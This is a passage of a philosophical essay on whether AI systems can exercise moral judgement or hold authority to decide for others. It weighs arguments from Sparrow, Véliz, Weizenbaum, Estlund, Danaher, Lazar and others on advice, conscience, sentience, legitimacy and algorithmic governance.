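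She also challenges Sparrow's emphasis on knowledge and remorse. People often know what is right and fail to do it because they are weak, selfish or not paying attention, and a machine might be better at following its own advice. Remorse may be how people learn to notice wrongs and care about them, but she suggests that another kind of being might notice what matters morally, and be moved by it, without feeling remorse. Sparrow would answer that a being incapable of remorse could not understand what it means to wrong someone. They disagree on this point, and Adam's story does not settle it.

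### Good judgement without authority

In Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability*, the ethicist Nikolaj Møller rejects Sparrow's conclusion about advice. His example is a couple in London, Ann and Greg, who want a family but worry about the environmental effects of having a child. They ask a moral adviser app whether to have a child, adopt one or do neither. It tells them not to have a child at all, which is not what they hoped to hear.

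Møller attributes three claims to Sparrow and gives counterexamples to each. The first is that people need body language, facial expressions and tone of voice to recognise wisdom. Møller replies that they can also recognise it in books, or in a paralysed army veteran who speaks through a machine. The second is that people must establish for themselves that an adviser is wise and compassionate. Møller describes someone asking a trusted friend, who passes the question on to someone she trusts. The third is that people should follow only advisers with moral authority. Møller's counterexample is Henry, a shy Christian with a stutter who judges Christian moral questions superbly but advises only those close to him. Møller concludes that what matters is whether the adviser is a better judge. For instance, someone who suspects a colleague is being harassed might sensibly ask an impartial friend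 who knows how to recognise harassment.

Sparrow has a good answer about Henry. The people who follow Henry's advice know how he has lived, so he has moral authority for them even if strangers have not noticed it. The chain of friends also ends with someone who knows the adviser. Sparrow also accepts that anyone can usefully explain a theory or a fact, and he does not say that people should take moral advice only from moral authorities.

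The veteran is a harder case for Sparrow, but his older paper suggests an answer. *The Turing Triage Test* imagines a machine like a filing cabinet, with lights that flash in one pattern for pain and another for happiness. The engineer who explained the patterns comes back and says that she was reading the wrong manual. Sparrow argues that nobody could then be sure what the machine felt, or whether it felt anything, and that a lifelike face would not help because people would still wonder how its makers had designed it. We don't normally have this doubt about human beings. Sparrow could therefore say that we trust the veteran's words because he is human and we learned what sincerity is from human faces and voices, even though his own face no longer moves.

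That plausibly explains why people believe the veteran. But it concerns whether an adviser has feelings, while Ann and Greg want to know whether its judgement is good. To answer them, Sparrow would have to rely on his claim that nobody can calculate how reliable a moral adviser is. That claim is too strong for the harassment case, where experienced people often agree and a poor judge will make recognisable mistakes. It is much more convincing for the decision whether to have a child, where the app's score would depend on who marked it, as it would for telling a dying patient the truth.

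Møller's own account is also partly compatible with Sparrow's view. He names two credentials for a moral judge, freedom from bias and relevant moral experience, which people gain by acting and seeing what follows. A machine might well be less biased than Ann and Greg, but it has never had to live with the consequences of a choice. Møller thought in 2022 that no AI system yet had the credentials, and he doubted that people would ever be comfortable making their hardest choices by consulting an app. On those choices, his view is close to Sparrow's. Sparrow and Flenady have since argued that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if people accept responsibility for them, which would apply to easy questions as well as hard ones.

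### Deciding about strangers

Adam's dilemma is about his own father, but Sparrow starts his paper by discussing uses of AI including weapons and programs that decide whether to foreclose on a mortgage. People make these kinds of decisions as part of a job, and often about strangers.

A housing official with forty flats and three hundred applications will never meet most of the applicants, though her decisions will matter enormously to them. If she falls ill, a colleague takes over the files, and no applicant can complain that the wrong person decided his case. She can hand over these decisions because they came to her with the job, whereas Gaita's climber could not hand over the question of what to do about his injured companion. But an applicant would have good reason to complain if the official and her colleague gave opposite answers on identical files. Winch's idea that both could be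 right may suit a captain in torment, but it would be a poor justification for deciding identical housing applications differently.

The official might still face a question that she can't give to her colleague. Suppose new rules require her to evict tenants who are a month behind with the rent, and she thinks this is cruel. Her colleague can do the evictions in her place, but she has to decide for herself whether she can take part in them and go on doing the job. Vere's question was partly of this kind, since he held an office too and had to discover whether he could do what he believed it required.

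Remorse is possible in official work too. In *The Turing Triage Test*, a hospital's senior medical officer must choose which of two patients to keep on life support after a power failure, and Sparrow says the choice could haunt her for years even if she could not have decided otherwise. He adds that remorse is directed at a particular victim, whose face or voice may come back to the wrongdoer in dreams. The housing official has no faces to remember, and may never find out which applicant slept in his car because she misread a form. Gaita would not excuse her for that reason. In one of his examples, a man irritably pushes away an old beggar, who falls and dies. Nobody would have given a thought to the beggar if he had died naturally, but the man who pushed him can no longer live with himself.

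If the official learned the name of the man in the car, she might feel something similar, and it would be to her credit. But her capacity for remorse does not give the applicants a reason to prefer her to a program that misreads fewer forms. They might prefer her because she could notice something odd in a file, or because they could appeal to her in person, but those reasons are different in kind from Sparrow's. His argument applies most clearly to her decision to enforce the rules, and to a buyer's decision to have a program enforce them for her. Neither person can leave that decision to the program, even if it allocates every flat.

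## Does moral judgement need a conscience, feelings or a human being?

Many people think that a program that allocated flats without misreading a single form would still lack something a good housing official has, but they disagree about what. Some say it would lack judgement, moral motives, feelings, practical wisdom or a conscience, while others say only that it isn't human, or isn't a person. These answers rule out different machines, and some would also rule out people who make moral decisions every day.

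### Judgement and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and worried when its users thought it was intelligent. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, his 1976 book distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is a computation that someone can eventually program, while choosing is the product of judgement, which can include non-mathematical factors such as emotions. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes Weizenbaum's argument that "judgment" is not the proper word for what computers do, because a logical process could have "only one outcome".

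Pope Francis drew a similar contrast with the verbs reversed. In a remark quoted in the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), he said that a machine "makes a technical choice among several possibilities", whereas human beings "not only choose, but in their hearts are capable of deciding". Both men thought that people do more than select an option, but it isn't clear from either verb what more they do.

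Having more than one possible outcome can't be what makes a decision a moral judgement. A chatbot's reply usually depends partly on a random draw, so the same question can get different answers, but nobody would call the draw judgement. An honest witness whose friend asks her to lie in court may be unable to do it, but that doesn't mean she showed no judgement in telling the truth.

The contrast between judging and calculating doesn't neatly separate people from machines either. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, traces it to the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, whom Weizenbaum quotes complaining that government policymakers "did not judge; they calculated". If officials can calculate when they ought to judge, the question is what they left out, and whether a machine would have to leave it out too.

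Weizenbaum's better argument is about upbringing. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, replied to a hostile review by one of the founders of AI research. He set no limit on how intelligent a computer could become, but argued that it learns about the world differently from a child, so its intelligence must remain alien to ours "with respect to a certain range of human affairs". According to a passage in *Judging Computation*, a computer might reach correct verdicts in court, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

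In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) answered that people who are deaf, mute and blind develop a view of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. He also refused to blame logic for bad decisions, because he thought a program's wrong answers come from the assumptions that someone put into it.

His example shows that people can understand human affairs without a great deal of the usual experience. But the people he mentions still have bodies, get hungry and usually grow up among people who love them, so the example doesn't show that a being without any of this could do the same. A language model has also learned from an enormous amount of what people have written about their lives, which is a kind of upbringing that the two men did not discuss. People still disagree about whether this makes the model less alien or only better at sounding familiar.

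The two men also argued about computer psychotherapy. Weizenbaum feared that patients would come to see themselves as objects, and he compared a machine's "cure" to a lobotomy. McCarthy replied that a lobotomy cures nobody if it destroys part of the patient's personality. He thought work on a computer therapist was premature, but he proposed to debate whether it would still be immoral if researchers took medicine's usual precautions in testing for efficacy and side effects. Researchers could test for damage to a patient's self-image as one such side effect, so Weizenbaum's objection is partly a prediction about patients that might hold for only some programs.

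### Doing the right thing for the right reason

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that even if an autonomous weapon never made a moral mistake, something would be wrong with its killing, because it could not act for the reasons that justify killing in war. They compare it with a soldier who obeys every rule but fights out of racial hatred. Most people would not want him in the army, because he does the right thing for a bad reason.

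Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, uses a related idea from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who holds that someone deserves praise for a right action only if she did it for the reasons that make it right. Véliz imagines a robot that sees a person struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. In her view the struggle is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason, because the robot has no desire to relieve anyone's arms and no idea what aching arms feel like. She says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons; people can only reprogram it. Some American colleges use algorithms to find poor and anxious people who might pay for a nearly worthless degree. Unlike the algorithm, a human recruiter could decide that this was wrong and resign.

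This describes the algorithms Véliz had in mind better than it describes chatbots. Someone can now change a chatbot's recommendation by telling it in plain English that it has forgotten about the children, and chatbots refuse some requests on the ground that they would hurt people. Véliz could say that the comment is just another input, that the refusal is a product of training, and that none of it matters to the machine. She may well be right, but then we can no longer see the difference between a reason and an instruction in how the machine responds to an argument, and the difference depends entirely on whether the machine cares.

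The racist soldier is a poor guide to how much caring matters, because he has a bad motive and the weapon has none. People distrust him partly because he would be glad if someone relaxed the rules. A closer comparison is a nurse who visits the sickest patient first only because she wants a promotion. She deserves less praise than a colleague who goes out of concern for the patient, but the patient has no grounds to complain that she came to him first.

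A guilty man has a complaint against a judge who gives him the correct sentence because she dislikes his accent, since she would have given it whatever the evidence. A program that responded to the evidence and ignored his accent would not wrong him in that way, even if it cared about nothing. Acting for moral reasons therefore seems to matter more for deserving praise than for making a decision that others should accept. Killing may be an exception, if respect for an enemy requires that whoever kills him take his death seriously.

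### Moral zombies

Véliz thinks caring requires sentience, by which she means at least the ability to feel pleasure and pain. She adapts a thought experiment from the philosophy of mind about a zombie, an exact physical copy of a human being that behaves like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, protect people from injustice and sometimes betray its friends, without feeling joy or guilt.

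Véliz argues that a being that feels nothing could not be a moral agent. It could not understand what it means to hurt someone, because that requires knowing what pain is like. It also could not value anything, so it could not act for moral reasons. A machine's "values" would only be entries on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. Véliz follows the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally.

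Véliz doesn't think moral agents need to have felt every kind of pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Psychopaths, she notes, may be very intelligent and able to discuss moral arguments, but they feel no remorse or sympathy, and some philosophers deny that they are full moral agents. Psychopaths are sentient, so sentience cannot be enough, but Véliz thinks moral emotions depend on it. She cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate pain better tend to be more callous.

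The zombie example also poses a problem for Véliz's argument. A zombie by definition does whatever a human being would do, so if one replaced a good magistrate, nobody would get a worse decision. Véliz imagines a woman asking a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and doubts that the zombie is responding to the woman's reason when it moves. But it still moves when a considerate person would. The woman loses only the sympathy, which would matter a great deal from her husband but less from a stranger.

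One of Véliz's two replies to functionalists, who think that acting like a moral agent is all there is to being one, is that machines follow substitutes for morality. A program designed not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children, and however many exceptions its designers added, it would get some new case wrong. This is a prediction about performance, so good performance in new cases would count against it. It also cannot apply to a true zombie, which never makes a mistake that a human being would not make.

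Her other reply, which she considers more important, is that treating algorithms as moral agents would let the people who make and use them escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful about calling machines moral agents, but it isn't evidence that they lack moral agency, because a belief can be true even if people would misuse it.

Véliz objects to saying that weapons "choose" their targets, because she thinks the language of moral decision-making fits only moral agents. Yet she concludes that moral zombies resemble algorithms in that they "make moral decisions as human beings would", determining who gets benefits and penalties. Such language is hard to avoid. Like the child who threw the stone, an algorithm may make a decision without being answerable for it, and Véliz's argument, if it works, shows only that nobody should praise or blame the algorithm.

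### Practical wisdom

Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, doubt that machines could make good enough moral judgements. They start from Aristotle's distinction between natural virtue and full virtue. Natural virtue consists of good habits of feeling and response. Full virtue adds *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what to do in a particular situation, including when to break a rule. Following the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, they compare a wise adult with a nice teenager, who wants to do the right thing but can't always tell what it is.

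Groff and Symons grant for the sake of argument that a machine trained on many admirable decisions could behave as well as a nice teenager. They deny that it could become wise, because no rule, however long or complicated, says what is wise to do in every situation. The only correct rule is to do what a wise person would do, which is no use to a programmer.

DeepMind trained a chatbot on 19 rules, but the rules could not settle conflicts between them. A hospital system might face the same problem if it learned from some examples to respect each patient and from others to be fair to the whole population. It would then need a way to decide which principle should take priority when there wasn't enough medicine. If its designers used a third set of examples to teach it this, what it learned from them might also need to be ranked against something else.

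In Groff and Symons's most ordinary example, a man has promised to water his colleague's geraniums every day. He then gets the chance to see Primus, a band he has wanted to see all his life, but he would have to stay away overnight. A teenager might insist that a promise is a promise, while some adults would forgive him for going. Groff and Symons expect that a machine, like the teenager, would be unable to weigh the concert against the promise.

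A present-day chatbot would probably suggest asking a neighbour to water the geraniums. Groff and Symons could reply that the chatbot was only generalising from its training, and that one sensible suggestion is not wisdom. But if a machine kept giving sensible answers to unfamiliar problems, it would be hard to say what it lacked. People don't have a final rule for ranking their principles either, and they also learn from examples and mistakes.

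Groff and Symons answer that a wise person has a rational power that, by definition, does not reduce to regular patterns of stimulus and response. Their conclusion therefore follows almost from the definition alone. But if human brains work according to regular physical laws, then either wisdom is compatible with such laws, and a machine's regularity does not rule it out, or no human being is wise. Groff and Symons accept that their view requires a different metaphysics, in which the powers of things are basic and do not reduce to regular sequences.

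They also admit that little of their argument will be conclusive for a Kantian or a utilitarian, since moral theories disagree about what a moral agent must be able to do. According to Groff and Symons, a utilitarian like John Stuart Mill would require an agent to calculate quantities and qualities of pleasure, and perhaps experience them, while a follower of Hume would require it to feel the right sentiments. Someone who thinks morality is mostly calculation has little reason to think machines are bad at it.

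Their practical warning is easier to accept. They would hesitate to let a nice teenager make decisions in combat or medicine, and they think a trained machine would be conformist, because it produces what is normal or probable given its data. A system that learned its morals from the respectable opinion of a slave-owning society would probably have defended slavery, as most but not all of the people who lived there did.

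### Conscience

*Antiqua et Nova*, a document by two Vatican departments, treats conscience as part of what separates people from machines. It states that, of the two, only the human being is "truly a moral agent", who decides freely and accepts the consequences. It also says that only human beings have enough self-awareness to listen to the voice of conscience and seek "the good that is possible in every situation". In the Vatican's view, listening to conscience is part of a relationship with truth and goodness, and ultimately with God, so it involves much more than checking an action against a list of rules.

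People without religious beliefs can agree that conscience is important, but conscience doesn't guarantee good decisions. An inquisitor could burn heretics with a clear conscience. A patient might reasonably prefer a reliable program to a doctor who refuses, on grounds of conscience, to give him the treatment he needs.

Conscience is more obviously valuable when it makes people refuse. If a government orders its officials to take children from their parents for no good reason, some of them will resign or quietly lose the files. A program would refuse only if its training led it to, and the government might pay someone to make it obey. Copies of the same program will also probably all refuse or all obey, whereas each official has their own conscience. This is a strong practical reason to keep people in such jobs, whether or not conscience comes from God. Machines could in principle provide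 a similar check if they differed from one another and their owners could not alter their refusals, though people might have good reason to fear such machines even more.

The Vatican text also says that human dignity doesn't depend on ability, so an unconscious patient has as much of it as her doctor. A machine would not acquire this dignity by matching human skills. But while the patient is unconscious, someone else must decide for her. Her dignity explains why that person should take great care over the decision, but not who or what may make it.

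### What tests of moral competence measure

A functionalist can reply to all these arguments that good decisions require sensitivity to moral considerations, and that it doesn't matter whether this sensitivity comes from conscience, feelings or training. People can test for it, at least in simple cases. A hospital could give its triage program the same patient's record twice, changing only his surname, and check whether his place in the queue stayed the same. It could then change the record to show worse breathing and see whether he moved up. Some nurses would probably do badly on the same test.

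In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), the psychologist Danica Dillion and colleagues studied how good a machine's moral reasoning seems to people. In the first comparison, Americans preferred moral explanations from an OpenAI model to those from a representative sample of other Americans. In the second, participants rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

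A professional ethicist is a demanding comparison, so the result counts against the idea that a machine's moral advice must sound shallow. But the participants rated how correct the advice seemed, and a fluent answer can seem more correct than it is. Someone who writes to an advice column has also already identified much of what matters morally, such as who lied to whom and why it bothers her, whereas a nurse on a ward has to notice for herself that a patient falls silent whenever his son comes in.

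Daniel Kilov and colleagues tested this ability to notice in *Discerning What Matters* (2025), comparing six language models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the ordinary people on standard stories, in which the moral features are obvious. The researchers then wrote new stories that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than the people. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the results are weak evidence of what machines can do now, but they do show how much the form of a test can inflate apparent ability.

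Written tests also don't show how a person or a machine will behave. Véliz's psychopaths know what other people think is right and can report it accurately, so they might do very well in an ethics exam. To predict behaviour, examiners have to watch what the person or machine does, preferably when it could gain something by behaving badly.

Even a perfect record of behaviour would not show whether a machine felt anything. How much that matters depends on why moral judgement is supposed to need feelings. If feelings matter because they help people notice suffering and respond to it, a machine that does this just as well doesn't need them. But some people think a person's fate should be decided by someone who cares about it, and no test result could satisfy them. Their view is more plausible for Adam's decision about his father than for the housing official's decisions on three hundred applications.

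### Humans, persons and office-holders

Someone who thinks all these tests are irrelevant may say that the right to make moral decisions for others belongs to a certain kind of being. It might belong only to humans, only to persons (defined by their psychology rather than their species), or only to those who hold an office or role.

| | Only humans | Only persons | Only office-holders |
|---|---|---|---|
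| Intelligent aliens | No | Yes | If someone appoints them |
| A machine that is a person | No | Yes | If someone appoints it |
| A court | Through its judges | Through its judges | Yes |
| A company | Through its directors and staff | Through its directors and staff | Within its legal powers |
| A written law | No | No | No, though it can create offices |

The aliens are a serious problem for the version that mentions only humans. If they arrived with courts, funerals and books about ethics, it would be absurd to say that no alien judge had ever had the right to sentence an alien thief. Humans might still keep aliens off human juries, as countries keep foreigners off theirs, but that rule would be about who belongs to a community, not what aliens are capable of.

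Austin has to reject this version too, because he traces authority to God, who on the Christian view had it before human beings existed.

The version that mentions persons gives a better answer about the aliens, but it also includes a machine that is self-aware, understands reasons and can regret what it has done. Excluding this machine because a company built it would mean judging by origins again. It would be very difficult to know whether a machine was a person, but that is a reason for caution in particular cases and does not show that no machine could be one.

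The version about offices best explains what is wrong with Stephan's robot on the Supreme Court. A law professor in the public gallery can't decide the case either, because nobody has appointed her. The US Constitution doesn't require justices to have studied law, though its framers obviously assumed they would be human. But this version fits private life badly, because a woman deciding whether to tell her brother about his wife's affair doesn't need an appointment to make that moral decision.

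### Does authority belong only to persons?

If authority resides only in persons, as Austin claims, we need to explain why courts, companies and laws all seem to bind people. Courts are the most interesting case, because a court can reach a decision that most of its judges reject. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. He does if he had a valid contract with the customer and broke it.

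| | Valid contract? | Did he break it? | Does he owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the judges vote on the outcome, the builder wins by two votes to one. If they vote on each question and apply the law to the answers, he loses, because a majority thinks there was a contract and a different majority thinks he broke it. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. Austin can reasonably say that the three judges hold the authority together. But if they vote question by question, the builder has to pay even though two of them think he shouldn't, so the decision depends as much on the procedure as on any judge's view of whether he should pay.

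A written law can settle a case with even less help. Many legal systems set a time limit for suing over a broken contract. A customer who sues a day late may lose a valid claim, which could ruin her, although nobody judged that she deserved to lose it. Stephan's live lawyer may only have to count the days. A company's rules can also bind its staff long after the directors who wrote them have died.

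As with the traffic light, Austin can point to the people who set up each arrangement. His thesis is convincing as an account of where authority comes from, but less so if it means that authority belongs to people independently of their positions. The right to sentence someone seems to go with the office, since a judge who retires loses it to her successor even though she keeps her wisdom and character.

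Austin and his opponents disagree about whether the holder of an office must be a person. He could fairly reply that no office has ever sentenced anyone without somebody in it, so a person has to hold it. But the history of courts and companies can't settle the question, because until recently only people could do the job.

### Permanent and temporary exclusions

Some of these requirements would exclude machines for ever, while others exclude them only as they now are.

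| What the decision-maker needs | How long this excludes machines |
|---|---|
| Wisdom, in Weizenbaum's sense | Until someone finds a way to make computers wise |
| A human upbringing | Permanently, for some human affairs |
| Sentience | Until a machine can feel |
| Practical wisdom, as Groff and Symons define it | Permanently, if machines work only by regular patterns |
| Conscience, as the Vatican describes it | Permanently, if only humans can have one |
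| Being human | Permanently |
| Being a person | Until a machine is one |
| Holding an office | Until someone with the power to do so appoints a machine |

Weizenbaum wrote that computers should not be given tasks that demand wisdom because people "do not now" know how to make computers wise. He told McCarthy that it would be wrong to conclude from present ignorance that computers could never do something, but he thought their upbringing would always differ from that of people. Véliz allows that robots might one day have desires and values of their own, though she thinks these would come from sentience rather than computing power, and that sentience may require a body.

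The Vatican text is harder to classify. It says AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment, which suggests this could change. But it also says no device working solely with data can measure up to what people learn from an illness or a reconciliation, and it treats conscience as part of human nature. It most likely means that machines may get better at imitating discernment without ever having a conscience.

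The permanent exclusions require stronger assumptions. They depend on a power of judgement that does not reduce to regular patterns, a religious account of human nature, a gap in upbringing that no amount of learning could close, or a preference for our own species that would also exclude the aliens. The temporary exclusions are easier to defend. If they rest on real requirements for making moral decisions, they are enough to keep Stephan's robot from being left in sole charge of a patient. But Stephan says that humans will always have the moral authority. The thesis he borrows from Austin supports this only if no machine could ever be a person, and he gives no argument for that.

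## Who may decide for the public?

Being right about a question does not give anyone the right to settle it for everybody else. This is a good argument for keeping Stephan's robot judge off the Supreme Court, even if the robot were a person with a conscience and a gift for writing opinions. The argument applies equally to brilliant human beings and needs no theory of what goes on inside a machine. Stephan doesn't make it in his MercatorNet essay, although it suits his example better than the claim about persons does. It concerns moral authority as a right to decide, in particular for a public most of whose members never agreed to it.

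### Experts and bosses

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) distinguishes two things a government needs, practical authority and legitimacy. A government has practical authority when its demand for taxes creates a duty to pay them. It has legitimacy when the process that produced its commands makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them. A state that wrongly jails people for not paying lacks legitimacy, however much power it has.

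Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people know better which ones are, but he thinks it is a fallacy to conclude that those people should rule. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. Even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from her patient's consent, not her training. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis, and expertise is a tempting one.

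Estlund uses religion to argue that knowing best does not give people a right to rule. If it did, and one religion were true, its believers should rule everyone else, including those who sincerely doubt that the believers know anything special. But even if the pope knew God's will directly, Estlund says, it would not follow that a state could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

Estlund therefore requires that a justification for ruling people be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. He doesn't say exactly which views qualify. People who think their race should rule the others have no veto, and in *Why Not Epistocracy?* he suggests that the same may be true of someone who complains that an arrangement gives too much power to the fairies. But an objection can count even if it is mistaken. This gives a good deal of discretion to whoever decides which views qualify, though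 letting every view count would give Nazis a veto over any constitution.

### A machine that beats the courts

Suppose a country's courts reach the right verdict in 90 cases out of 100, and a machine does so in 97. The argument for replacing the courts goes like this:

1. Some verdicts are correct and others are not, whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. The machine reaches the correct verdict more often than any court.
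3. Whatever reaches the correct verdict most often should have the authority to decide.

Estlund would accept the first step, and the second is assumed in the example. He would reject the third because it leaves out whether the people subject to the machine's decisions could accept that it judges better.

Whether citizens could reasonably deny that the machine is more accurate depends on the kind of case. If the question is whether a company underpaid its tax, auditors can check the machine's answers against the accounts. After ten thousand checked cases, someone who still denied that it was more accurate might be unreasonable. But there are no agreed answers about how long a burglar should spend in prison or how far free speech extends. The machine's score on these questions, as on whether to tell a dying patient the truth, would depend on who marked it, and a citizen with different views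 on punishment could reject it without being crazy or vicious. Supreme courts hear many cases of this sort.

Estlund's reply to John Stuart Mill suggests another objection. Mill wanted every adult to have a vote and educated people to have extra ones. Estlund concedes for the sake of argument that education helps people govern wisely. But he argues that educated people may also be more prone to something that damages their judgement, such as racial or class bias, which could cancel the benefit. A citizen might suspect the same of a machine that learned from past judgements. Its makers can test for the biases they have thought of, but they would find it harder to reassure the citizen about the others.

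Aristotle had a different objection to rule by the wisest. He thought even the wisest person would usually decide better by consulting others, except someone so far ahead of them that consulting them would only do harm. A machine might one day be that far ahead of people, in which case only Estlund's objection would still hold.

It is also hard to explain by accuracy alone why anyone should respect the machine's three wrong verdicts. A jury's wrong verdicts do bind people, at least within limits. If a jury convicts an innocent woman after a fair trial, her jailer may not release her, even if he has worked out that she is innocent. Estlund argues that the verdict binds because of the procedure that produced it. The procedure must have some tendency to find the truth, since nobody would owe much respect to a court that tossed coins, but it need not be the most accurate one available. Raz could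 answer, using his normal justification thesis, that people would do better overall by treating every verdict of the machine as binding. He would still be inferring authority from expertise, but taking the machine's mistakes into account.

This doesn't exclude machines permanently. Estlund thinks democracy has authority because, of all the generally acceptable procedures, it is the best at reaching good decisions. If a machine for assessing tax became acceptable to every qualified point of view, its accuracy would count strongly in its favour, and he would find it difficult to justify keeping a less accurate tax inspector.

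The people whom courts wrongly judge have the best complaint against Estlund. In the example, courts give a wrong verdict to ten people in every hundred, and the machine would do so to only three. *The right to a competent electorate* (2011) argues that citizens have a right to have any political power over them exercised competently, by competent people, and concludes that giving everyone a vote is unjust. An innocent prisoner could adapt this argument and ask why he should stay in prison to spare the feelings of people with mistaken doubts about a machine that would have acquitted him. Estlund can reply that the prisoner is entitled to a competent court, not to the best imaginable one, but this is hard to tell an innocent man, and it gets harder as the gap between the two error rates widens.

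Other philosophers resist rule by experts without relying on what people find acceptable. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority can be justified only if it makes up for the failings of those who obey, and only if obeying doesn't expose them to much the same failings. For example, a public too prejudiced to judge defendants fairly may also be too prejudiced to pick a fair machine. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, which doubts that Estlund's argument blocks every form of rule by the knowledgeable, points out that the way a decision is made can affect which options are available, and that the second-best of several good options may be better than the best of several poor ones. Witnesses might come forward for a court they trust but not for a machine they distrust, so the machine would have worse evidence to judge, even if it judged that evidence perfectly.

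### Rule by algorithm

Governments are more likely to hand over public decisions to machines gradually than to appoint a robot judge. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit what the people in it can do. He intends the term to be neutral, and doesn't mean that computers seize power. He argues that public procedures are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder.

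Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each new item wherever there is shelf space. Books end up beside kettles, and workers can find things only by following a route that the algorithm plots. They know the system is meant to be efficient, but none of them could understand how it works. Danaher fears that tax offices and courts may become like this. He thinks a state must treat the people it coerces as moral equals, which means letting them examine and criticise the factors that an auditing program uses to pick out likely tax evaders. Knowing the program's purpose isn't enough. Trade secrets and official secrecy often prevent this scrutiny. Even without them, programs that learn their own rules are hard to interpret, and each works in combination with many others.

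Danaher doesn't find an easy remedy, either. A human reviewer can do little with a decision that nobody understands, and if only specialists understand it, they become a new elite. Giving each citizen a personal AI assistant might not help. Danaher cites chess teams that paired people with computers, in which strong players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the computer too often. He still doesn't recommend getting rid of the algorithms, because they can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss and might be less biased than officials.

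The robot judge is an awkward case for Danaher, because anyone could read its opinions. He was thinking mainly of programs that find patterns in data but can't output reasons for their results, whereas today's language models can produce explanations of any length. Those explanations may be inaccurate, but lawyers have long suspected human judges of deciding first and finding reasons afterwards. If the robot's opinions accurately explained its decisions, Danaher's remaining objection would be the lack of participation, since a litigant could understand every word and still have had no say in who or what judged her.

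Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because an opaque government goes on to violate people's rights and its own obligations to them. Algorithms, he adds, don't seem to have obligations of this kind. That may be true of the program, but the ministers who install it certainly have obligations to the public, and they still have them after they hand over the work.

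### What, how and who

Seth Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* concentrates on the power that people exercise over others through computer systems. These systems, the "automatic authorities" of the title, substantially determine what people may know, what they may have and what their options will be. Lazar allows that a system might itself exercise power, even if it is not a moral agent, if it can substantially affect people and nobody effectively controls it. In his view, all power of some people over others faces three objections, even when they use it well: it can limit individual freedom, it places one person above another, and it may prevent people from shaping the terms of their common life.

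Good results may outweigh these objections, but Lazar thinks they are not enough to answer them fully. He argues that power must serve justified ends (the "what" standard), follow proper procedures ("how") and be held by those with the authority to use it ("who"). During the Covid pandemic, Google and Apple designed a system for phones that warned people they had been near someone infected. It protected privacy by storing no central list of contacts, so health authorities could not use it to help their own contact tracers. Lazar objects that the companies lacked the authority to decide how to balance privacy and health, even though they may have chosen the right balance.

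The robot judge could do well on the first two standards if its rulings were just and consistent and people could challenge them. It would still need the authority to decide for the public, and so would its makers, because every copy of the program includes their choices. Lazar notes that the chief executive of the company behind COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, can affect bail decisions in many jurisdictions by choosing one measure of fairness over another. Previously, an individual could do that only through legislatures or courts.

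Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. They don't need to follow every calculation to do this. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly calls for reasons that the public can understand, or credible substitutes for them, but doesn't require that anyone be able to analyze every output.

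But freedom and equality can also support automation. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) argues that replacing officials' discretion with automated systems brings a society closer to the rule of law, because it leaves less room for some people to dominate others. A mother whose benefits depend on a caseworker's opinion of her has to please him. She doesn't have to please a program that applies a published rule, and it doesn't outrank her socially.

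Automation may protect people from bad-tempered officials, but it may also expose them to abuse by whoever writes the program, who could have more power than all the caseworkers together. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials who disagree with one another and can resist from within. Whether people gain from automation therefore depends on who can change the program and who can stop them.

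### Is there a right to a human decision?

If legitimacy required a human decision-maker, the people affected should presumably have a right to one. European law contains a version of this right. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers four possible grounds for such a right and rejects them all.

| Ground for the right | Huq's reply |
|---|---|
| Humans decide more accurately | On tasks that both can do, machines often make fewer errors |
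| People should be able to take part and give their reasons | Human review creates errors as well as correcting them |
| The state owes each person a reasoned, individual decision | Officials often give no reasons, and good human judgement relies on generalisations too |
| Human decisions benefit society more widely, for instance by slowing the state down | Audits and changes to institutions can usually do this better than individual rights |

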